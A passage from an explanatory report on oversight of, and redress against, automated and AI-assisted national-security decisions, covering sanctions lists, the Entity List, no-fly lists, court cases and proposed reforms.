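Other European law covers some of what these exclusions leave out. The EU's highest court held in 2020 that a government can't avoid EU privacy law merely by citing national security when it orders telecoms companies to keep or hand over data. But EU law generally does not apply when an agency intercepts the data itself, without involving a company. The EU's general privacy law also covers banks that screen customers for sanctions, because the banks are private companies handling personal data.

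The European Convention on Human Rights covers more, because it also binds intelligence agencies. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights required safeguards at every stage of bulk interception, including independent authorisation at the start and independent review afterwards. The judgment did not concern AI, but an agency that uses a model to select intercepted messages for analysts would struggle to argue that this stage needs no safeguards.

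### Britain and Canada

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees interception, hacking and the use of bulk data. A minister signs a warrant for the most intrusive powers, and one of the commissioner's fellow judges must normally approve it before it takes effect. A refusal stops the activity unless the commissioner overturns it on review. The commissioner's office inspects agencies and reports every year, although the prime minister can remove sensitive passages before publication.

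The commissioner's oversight is stronger than most American oversight, but it is tied to the legal powers that agencies use to obtain and examine data, so a model that summarises reports an agency already holds may get much less attention. Sanctions and export licences are outside the commissioner's remit.

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency can examine national-security work in any federal department. It has access to almost everything except cabinet secrets, but departments can reject its recommendations. A separate Intelligence Commissioner must approve some activities of the two main intelligence agencies before those activities begin.

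Canada's review agency has looked at threat scoring directly. It found that the country's border agency had not consistently justified how it selected air passengers for closer examination, which created a risk of discrimination. Poor records also made it hard to verify whether each choice was lawful. The review agency published these findings without revealing the list of warning signs, which smugglers could have used to avoid selection. Its broader remit was more useful here than a British-style judge's power to refuse warrants, because choosing passengers from airline data does not require a warrant.

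### How much has to stay secret?

Agencies have good reasons to keep some things secret. If a list of data sources shows that an agency can read a certain messaging service, the agency's targets will stop using that service. A smuggler who knows which routes and payment methods raise an alert can avoid them. Losing a source can do serious harm. Members of the intelligence committees say that about 60% of the president's daily briefing draws on Section 702.

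But secrecy also hides mistakes and illegal conduct. In 2024 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sued for records of the FBI's failures to follow surveillance safeguards. The FBI found 39,650 pages that might be relevant and planned to release the first 128 in August 2026, according to Tuccille. At 128 pages a month, releasing the rest would take almost 26 years.

The reasons for keeping a system secret from the public rarely justify keeping it secret from a judge or inspector with a security clearance. They can examine the model, its data and the threats it missed without alerting an opponent. The public needs less detail, mainly enough to judge whether the system works and whether anyone corrects its mistakes.

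False-alert rates are usually safe to publish. For example, a smuggler could not use the European Commission's figures on passenger screening to avoid being flagged. An agency could also investigate a sample of alerts and publish the share that were correct.

The share of threats that a system misses is more sensitive. If an agency announces that it misses half of all couriers, a gang can work out that sending two gives it a 75% chance of getting at least one through, provided the agency's chances of catching each are independent. Disclosure can still help, as a 2015 case that didn't involve modern AI shows. The press learned that undercover testers had got banned items past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, and the government replaced the acting head of the screening agency and ordered changes. A sensible compromise would be to give cleared overseers the full results at once and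 publish a summary after the agency has fixed the weakness.

Override rates, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, contain no information about how the software selects people. They are hard to interpret alone, because a low rate could mean that the software is good or that reviewers approve everything. They are much more informative alongside an error rate. For example, if reviewers reject half of 10,000 alerts and an audit finds that only 1% of the 10,000 were correct, the reviewers approved at least 4,900 false alerts.

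An agency can publish how many people it has removed from a list, how many frozen accounts it has released and how long these corrections took. A low count may only mean that people don't know they are on the list, so the agency should also publish the number of people affected and how many corrections began with its own checks.

Even totals can reveal sensitive information if they are too detailed. If a monthly figure for one small airport doubles just after a new rule takes effect, smugglers may work out what changed. Publishing annual totals for several airports combined, with small numbers rounded, would largely prevent this.

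AI may soon influence which Pentagon documents the public can read. In October 2026 the Pentagon launched a pilot programme to manage its classification processes with AI (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). In its memo, the Pentagon blames outdated procedures for "dysfunction". Faster declassification would help outside researchers, but a model trained on past decisions could learn to classify too much. The Pentagon could check for this by having people review a random sample of the documents the software recommends keeping secret.

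The table shows who holds each power in the United States in December 2026, with EU authorities added for infrastructure.

| Field | See the system | Demand tests | Stop its use | Publish findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Treasury's inspector general and AI board; bank supervisors for banks' software | Treasury, for high-impact civilian AI; bank supervisors | Treasury, Congress | Inspector general, Treasury |
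| Export controls | Commerce's inspector general; few outsiders for exporters' software | Commerce, for its own high-impact AI | Commerce, Congress | Inspector general, congressional committees |
| Intelligence | Cleared committees, inspectors general; the surveillance court for some collection | Agency heads, under a policy not yet public | President, agency heads, Congress; the court for collection it must approve | Committees and inspectors general, after removing secrets |
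| Threat scoring | Inspectors general; the privacy board for counterterrorism, if it has a quorum | The agency, under M-25-21 unless the system is exempt | Agency heads, Congress, courts in some cases | Inspectors general; the privacy board, if it has a quorum |
| Infrastructure | Operators, and regulators in some sectors | Operators, some regulators; EU authorities for high-risk AI from December 2027 | Operators, some regulators | Regulators, accident investigators |

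## How a wrongly flagged person or company can seek correction

Recourse for a wrongly flagged person or company has five steps: learning of the decision, seeing the reasons for it, reaching someone independent who can change it, having every copy of the record corrected, and obtaining compensation for the loss. The first two steps matter most, because nobody can contest a decision they don't know about or rebut evidence they haven't seen.

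| Route | Learning of it | Seeing the reasons | Independent decider | Correcting every copy | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFAC sanctions list | Yes, the list is public | Unclassified material only | Courts, which defer to OFAC | No guarantee | Very rare |
| Account closed by a bank | Yes, but often not why | Rarely | Usually none | No guarantee | Rare |
| UN list for Al-Qaida and Islamic State | Yes | Most of them, in a redacted report | An ombudsperson, who recommends | Each state updates its own list | None |
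| EU sanctions list | Yes | Yes, or a summary if secret | EU courts | Only within the EU | Possible |
| Entity List | Yes, the list is public | A short published explanation | Almost none | No guarantee | None |
| US no-fly list | Some travellers, if they ask | Sometimes a summary | Federal appeals courts | The traveller can't check | Very rare |
| Air strike or blackout | Yes, from its effects | Only if investigators publish | Rarely for a strike | Too late to help | Voluntary payments, or a lawsuit against a company |

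### Petitions to OFAC

A person or company on an OFAC list can ask for removal under 31 C.F.R. § 501.807. The rule, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 31. Money and Finance*, lets petitioners argue that OFAC had too little basis for the listing or that circumstances have changed. They can also offer a remedy, such as replacing a director. OFAC may refuse to meet them. It must give a written decision, but the rule sets no deadline. The office that made the listing usually also decides the petition.

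OFAC received 87 delisting petitions in 2020, 100 in 2021 and 124 in 2022, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New Russia Sanctions Leading to Surge in Delisting Requests* (2023). It now expects about 300 a year, according to its *Renewal of OMB Authorization No. 1505-0164*. Erich Ferrari, a lawyer who specialises in these petitions, told Export Compliance Daily that the quickest decisions took 12 to 18 months and some took five years. A former OFAC official said that when new designations rise, staff have less time for removals. McLoone's *Iranian Captain Sues OFAC Over Delay In Blacklist Removal* (2026) reports that a former captain of an Iranian oil tanker sued OFAC in April 2026, alleging a delay of nearly four years.

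Sanctions can also prevent a petitioner from carrying out the remedy it offers. VFC Solutions, a Cypriot consulting company, proposed to cut its ties with Alexander Volfovich, a director and shareholder. In its court complaint, VFC Solutions (2025) says he resigned but that Cypriot authorities stopped him from giving up his shares, probably because of the US sanctions. OFAC refused the petition in September 2025. This is only the company's account, but a registrar who fears sanctions could easily block a transaction that would help a petitioner get off the sanctions list.

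OFAC opened an online Reconsideration Portal on 29 June 2026. According to OFAC (2026), the portal collects the necessary information at the start so that staff don't have to send repeated questionnaires. Petitioners supply identity documents, their addresses for the last five years and their evidence. They can also request a "courtesy document", which OFAC describes as a list of sources for the unclassified information behind a listing. Such a list might reveal that OFAC relied on an article about someone else with the same name, but it would not reveal a mistake in a classified report.

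The portal does not add a deadline for decisions or an independent decision-maker. Before the launch, one commenter asked for statistics on outcomes and workload, and for access at the start of the process to the exhibits behind a listing. Neither request is among the suggestions that OFAC says it adopted. Without figures on outcomes and waiting times, outsiders can't tell whether the portal speeds up decisions.

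A petitioner can petition again after a refusal, but OFAC (2026) warns that it may reject a new petition without new arguments or evidence. A petitioner who has not seen the classified reasons can only guess which new evidence would help.

OFAC tells people who are mistaken for someone on the list, as Cindi Gonzalez was in the earlier example, to contact its compliance hotline instead. A separate rule, § 501.806 in Counsel Stack's copy of the regulations, covers property that a bank blocked because of mistaken identity or a typing error. Each year, OFAC expects nearly 58,000 reports of blocked financial assets and 1,322 reports of unblocked or transferred property. These figures don't give an error rate, because OFAC can also release property under a licence and a wrongly matched customer may never ask for a release.

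### How closely American courts look

A petitioner can sue if OFAC refuses to delist them. OFAC listed Kamaluddin Nabizada, an Afghan, for financing a branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. He petitioned for removal in October 2022, OFAC refused in 2024, and a federal judge upheld the refusal in August 2026, almost four years after the petition. According to Lester's *US District Court rejects Afghan sanctions delisting application* (2026), Nabizada denied involvement in a bank corruption scheme, but OFAC had listed him over oil sales. The judge also held that the government did not have to show Nabizada classified evidence. The judge received the full classified record privately, according to LAW.co's *Nabizada v. Blinken* (2026).

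Ljiljana Karadzic, the wife of the convicted Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadzic, petitioned OFAC in April 2020 and in May 2023 sued over the delay. OFAC refused her petition five months after she sued, which made her complaint about the delay moot. The judge in *Karadzic v. Palluconi*, heard in the US District Court for the District of Columbia, then upheld the refusal under a standard that is "extremely deferential" to the executive in such cases. The judge found enough evidence in the unclassified record alone, including Karadzic's public statements and her refusal to help find her husband.

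Neither case shows that OFAC listed the wrong person. But a judge who asks only whether an agency reasoned sensibly from its file may not discover that the file mixes up two people, especially if the evidence containing the error is secret.

Courts can be firmer about delay. In 2010 an appeals court ordered the State Department to let an Iranian exile group, the People's Mojahedin Organization, rebut unclassified evidence for its place on a separate terrorist list. Nearly two years later, the D.C. Circuit (2012) found that the department still had not made a decision that a court could review. The judges said the group was stuck in "administrative limbo" (quoted in Lawfare's *Court Gives State Department Deadline to Resolve FTO Status of Iranian Group*). They gave the department four months to decide, and it removed the group from the list before the deadline.

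A court that defers to the government on national security can still reject weak evidence, as one did in Xiaomi's case in 2021. On 14 January the Pentagon designated the Chinese smartphone maker as a company linked to China's military, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The Pentagon relied mainly on a state award to Xiaomi's founder and on the company's investment in 5G and AI. The judge noted that more than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award and that both technologies were becoming standard in consumer electronics. He blocked the ban on 12 March, and the designation ended in May.

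Xiaomi could pay for a quick lawsuit, and the Pentagon had set out its reasons in a short memo whose flaws a judge could identify. No AI is known to have been involved. If the Pentagon had relied on a threat score instead, the judge would have needed the underlying data and some idea of how often such scores are right.

### Kadi and the UN Ombudsperson

European courts require more. In October 2001 the UN Security Council listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of Al-Qaida, and the EU froze his assets without showing him any evidence. The EU's highest court struck down the freeze in 2008 because it violated his rights to defend himself and to have a court review his case. The EU then sent him a short summary of reasons and listed him again.

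In its second *Kadi* judgment, in July 2013, the EU's Court of Justice required a sanctions listing to rest on at least one sufficiently detailed reason with a solid factual basis. If the person disputes the reasons, the EU has to support them. It can withhold evidence from the person for security reasons, but the judges must see that evidence and decide whether a summary would be fair. If the authorities won't give the evidence to the court, the judges must decide the case on the material they have.

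The UN removed Kadi from its sanctions list in October 2012, eleven years after listing him. The United States kept him on its own list until November 2014, and a US federal judge had upheld that listing in March 2012. The outcome therefore depended heavily on which court reviewed the case.

EU courts can also award damages. In 2014 they awarded €50,000 for reputational harm to Safa Nicu Sepahan, an Iranian company that the EU had listed without adequate evidence. The company had claimed millions for lost business, but the judges found that it had not proved those losses.

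Partly in response to the first *Kadi* judgment, the Security Council created an ombudsperson in 2009 to review petitions from people on its Al-Qaida list, which now also covers Islamic State. The ombudsperson gathers information from governments, interviews the petitioner and recommends whether to keep the listing. A recommendation to remove someone takes effect unless the Council's sanctions committee unanimously rejects it or a member refers the case to the full Council. According to the United Nations, the committee had never overturned a recommendation as of May 2024.

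By September 2024 the committee had decided 102 cases this way and granted 71 of the requests, or 70% (Malanjum, 2024, *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*). This figure doesn't show how much of the list was wrong, because people with stronger cases are more likely to apply and the ombudsperson asks whether there is enough evidence now, not whether the original listing was justified. The two most recent completed cases took 13 and 14 months from the start of the process to a decision.

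Petitioners now receive the ombudsperson's report with only security-sensitive passages removed, which gives them much more information than OFAC's list of sources. The ombudsperson has 22 agreements or arrangements for access to classified information but can't force a government to share any. Seven governments did not reply in those two cases. Malanjum also complained that his office lacked full autonomy and that the UN's cash shortage was making it harder to interview petitioners in person.

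No new petitions arrived in the six months his report covered, possibly, he thought, because listed people did not know about the process. The office covers only this list, and its mandate runs until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*.

### Leaving the Entity List

A company on the Entity List can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security in writing to remove it. The End-User Review Committee, the group of departments that made the listing, decides the request. The committee adds companies by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, so one department can keep a company on the list even if every other department votes to remove it. The rules generally call for a vote within 30 days after the chair circulates a proposal, though members can postpone it. The bureau publishes removals, but there are no regular public figures on refusals or on how long applicants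 wait in total.

The company can't appeal within the Commerce Department. It also can't bring the kind of lawsuit that Xiaomi won, because the 2018 export-control law excludes most claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts review whether an agency acted reasonably. Courts can still hear constitutional claims and claims that officials clearly exceeded their powers.

Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that the government listed in July 2020 over alleged forced labour, made the second kind of claim. Two years later, an appeals court refused to suspend the listing because the company was unlikely to prove such a clear violation. The court did not decide whether the evidence of forced labour was sound.

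A company that an exporter drops because of a faulty ownership record has even less recourse. It is not on the list, so the committee has nothing to remove. The company can only try to persuade the exporter or the data supplier that the record is wrong.

### Travellers on a list

The Department of Homeland Security runs the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP) for people who have repeated trouble at airports or borders. Applicants receive a number that helps airlines distinguish them from someone on a watchlist with a similar name. The number is useful in cases of mistaken identity but does little for people who were themselves put on the list without good reason.

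For years the programme's letters neither confirmed nor denied that an applicant was on a list. After a federal judge in Oregon ruled in 2014 that this was unfair to people on the no-fly list, the government changed its procedure. US citizens and permanent residents who have been unable to board a flight can now ask whether they are on that list and may receive an unclassified summary of the reasons. The head of the Transportation Security Administration makes the final decision, which a federal appeals court can review. Foreigners and people who face only extra screening still do not learn whether they are on a list.

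Two earlier cases involved the no-fly list but no known use of AI. In 2004, an FBI agent put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Stanford student, on the list by ticking the wrong boxes. She asked for redress in March 2005, and the reply came almost a year later without saying whether she was on a list. She sued in 2006, and the agent discovered his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him in 2013.

In January 2014, nine years after the police detained Ibrahim, a judge ordered the government to trace and correct every record that contained the error, but he did not order the State Department to give her a visa. She received $225,000 from a settlement with the San Francisco police and others involved in her arrest, but no damages from the federal government. Her lawyers valued their work at more than $3 million and then spent years arguing over how much of that the government should pay. Few travellers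 could find lawyers willing to risk not being paid for so much work.

Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, was abroad in 2010 when, he says, FBI agents told him he was on the no-fly list and offered to help remove him if he became an informant. He sued in 2013. The government removed him from the list in 2016 without explaining why it had listed him, then argued that the case was over.

In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The government had promised not to list him again based on the information it then had, but that did not rule out listing him again for the same kind of conduct. The decision let his lawsuit continue but did not require the government to tell him why he had been listed. He had still not been given the reasons fourteen years after he learned of the listing.

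### Secret evidence and cases nobody can bring

When the government shows classified evidence to a judge alone, as it did in Nabizada's case, the judge can use evidence that the person suing can't answer. If the government invokes the state secrets privilege, the evidence is excluded from the case entirely. This may protect a secret, but it can also end a lawsuit that the person might otherwise have won.

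Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen, had almost the same name as an Al-Qaida suspect. In 2004 the CIA held him in Afghanistan for months before releasing him. American courts dismissed his lawsuit because it would expose state secrets, but in 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ordered Macedonia, which had handed him over to the CIA, to pay him €60,000. People mistook him for the suspect, but a name-matching program could make a similar mistake.

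Courts sometimes ask for a compromise over classified evidence. In a 2012 case about an Islamic charity, another federal appeals court held that OFAC should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence. The charity still lost most of its case because the judges concluded that neither step would have changed the outcome.

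A plaintiff must also have standing, which means showing a concrete harm that a court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists could not challenge a surveillance law because they could not prove that the government was intercepting their calls, and only the government knew whether it was. Even proving that a flag was wrong may not be enough. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had mistakenly issued sanctions alerts about people, but only those whose alerts it had sent to other businesses could claim damages for the error.

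When a bank closes a customer's account, there may be no government decision to challenge, because the closure is the bank's private business decision. US banks often don't have to explain a closure, and the law forbids them to tell a customer that they have reported her as suspicious. If Gonzalez loses her account because of repeated false matches, OFAC can truthfully tell her that it has taken no action against her. EU residents have somewhat more protection, including a right to a basic payment account, although a bank can refuse to open one if doing so would break money-laundering rules.

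### What AI makes harder

All of these cases began with a person who knew that something had happened, but a threat score can leave fewer signs. A traveller who is questioned for two hours can't tell whether an officer was curious or software gave her a high score, so she has no reason to ask for the score's data or error rate.

An agency may be unable to reconstruct why its software flagged someone. Suppose the agency acts on scores of 80 or more, and the software gives a traveller 87 in March. By the time she complains in September, the developer has retrained the model, and the same file scores 62. Unless the agency saved the original data, the model version and the threshold, no one can explain the original score. A language model could write a convincing explanation afterwards, but that would not prove that the reasons it gave had produced the score.

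Record-keeping can fail even when people make the decisions. Treasury OIG's *TFI's Ukraine-/Russia-related Sanctions Program Complied With Requirements* (2024) found that the Treasury had not consistently completed its records of designation decisions or closed them on time.

Vendors can also refuse to disclose how their software works. EU privacy law gives people some protection against this when a private company makes the decision. An Austrian woman was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit score. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that she had a right to know, in terms she could understand, which of her data the company had used and how. A company that claims trade secrets must give them to a court or regulator, which decides how much to disclose. The same reasoning could help a customer whose bank scores her automatically, but it doesn't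 apply to an intelligence agency's own national-security work.

Correcting every copy is harder still. The U.S. Treasury can't know everyone who downloads its sanctions lists. Suppose 40 companies have copied a mistaken entry and each has a 95% chance of applying the correction. The chance that all 40 apply it is about 13% (0.95⁴⁰), and on average two keep the old version. A model trained on the mistaken entry may also keep flagging similar people after every database is corrected.

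Governments can also keep copies deliberately. In 2002 the United States sent Maher Arar, a Canadian, to Syria, where he was tortured. A Canadian inquiry later cleared him and found that US officials had probably relied on inaccurate information from the Canadian police. Canada apologised in 2007 and paid him C$10.5 million, but the United States kept him on its watchlist.

### When correction comes too late

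Correcting the target database would remove the cause of the mistake that killed children at the school in Minab, but it would not undo the harm to their families. The families are unlikely to win damages in an American court, because US law bars most claims arising from combat or from harm in another country. The Pentagon can make condolence payments, but families have no right to them.

An agreement between governments may produce more, though slowly. In 1996, almost eight years after the USS *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without accepting legal liability. Iran had taken the case to the International Court of Justice, which the families could not have done themselves.

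People harmed by an infrastructure failure may be able to sue a company, but contracts and utility rules often limit what they can recover. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta Air Lines pursue most of its claims against CrowdStrike over the 2024 outage. Delta, which put its losses at about $500 million, could afford to sue. Suing would make little financial sense for any one of the 2,500 homes that lost power in the substation example, because a lawyer would cost more than the food that spoiled.

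The EU's new product liability directive should help some people who suffer greater harm. It covers death, injury and damage to private property, but not a company's lost profits. It applies to software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes one too hard to prove.

### Would the proposed reforms work?

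Agencies could tell people they were flagged once the investigation has ended. US wiretap law already works roughly this way. A judge must normally have the target notified within 90 days after the wiretap ends, but can postpone the notice for good reason.

The security objection to notifying people is that a gang could send ten members through an airport and learn from the letters which ones the software had flagged. A longer delay before sending the letters would make that information less useful. Cost also limits whom an agency can notify. The office with 10,000 alerts a day would have to send 3.65 million letters a year to notify everyone. It would send at most 182,500 if it wrote only to people whose alerts analysts wanted to act on, who are also the people most likely to have been harmed.

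Britain and Canada let security-cleared lawyers, called advocates, see secret evidence and challenge it on a person's behalf. An advocate might notice that a classified report gives a different birth date from the petitioner's passport. But after seeing the evidence, advocates generally can't discuss it with the person they represent, who may be the only one able to explain a suspicious meeting. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2009 that detainees must receive enough information to give their advocates useful instructions.

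Agencies object that every additional reader increases the risk of a leak. The cost would be modest for OFAC. If an advocate spent 40 hours on each of 300 petitions a year, the work would take about seven full-time lawyers.

If decisions were reviewed again automatically, a person would not have to petition. According to Charity & Security Network, a group of governments recommended changes in 2012 that would have made the UN's sanctions procedures fairer and more transparent. EU sanctions on individuals already expire unless governments renew them, usually every six or twelve months. But governments often renew long lists together, which leaves little time to consider each name.

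An agency can review old entries without waiting for petitions, as OFAC did in July 2026. It removed 84 people and entities from its sanctions lists, including some who had died and some it had listed more than 20 years earlier, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative*. It also resolved 18 sets of duplicate entries and added missing details, such as dates of birth, to other entries.

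A full review would be expensive. If a list had 15,000 entries, spending ten hours on each one every three years would occupy about 30 full-time staff. The agency could start with entries that have no date of birth or rest on a single source, because they are the most likely to cause or contain mistakes.

An agency needs to record who received the original flag so that it can send them any correction. EU privacy law requires organisations to tell recipients about a correction unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. An intelligence agency may need to hide its partners' names from the person concerned, but it can send those partners the correction through the same secure channel as the flag. For a public list, the agency could publish each removal under the entry's permanent number and require regulated banks to apply it within a day. The disadvantage is that future employers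 and lenders can learn from the removal notice that the person was once on the list.

A compensation fund could make fixed payments without requiring each person to sue. In the earlier example, 99 innocent customers lost a combined 5,940 days of account access. At $50 for each day of a mistaken freeze, the fund would pay them $297,000. The three-day expiry in that example would reduce the total to $43,350. An agency that had to pay from its own budget would therefore have a reason to correct mistakes sooner.

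An agency that paid compensation from its own budget would have a reason to avoid mistakes, but also a reason not to admit them. Paying from a central fund would weaken both incentives. Some money might also go to people who posed a real threat that the agency could not prove. That risk would be tolerable for short freezes because the payments would be small, but a fund for businesses that had failed or people who had spent years on a list would need someone independent to examine each claim, including the secret evidence.
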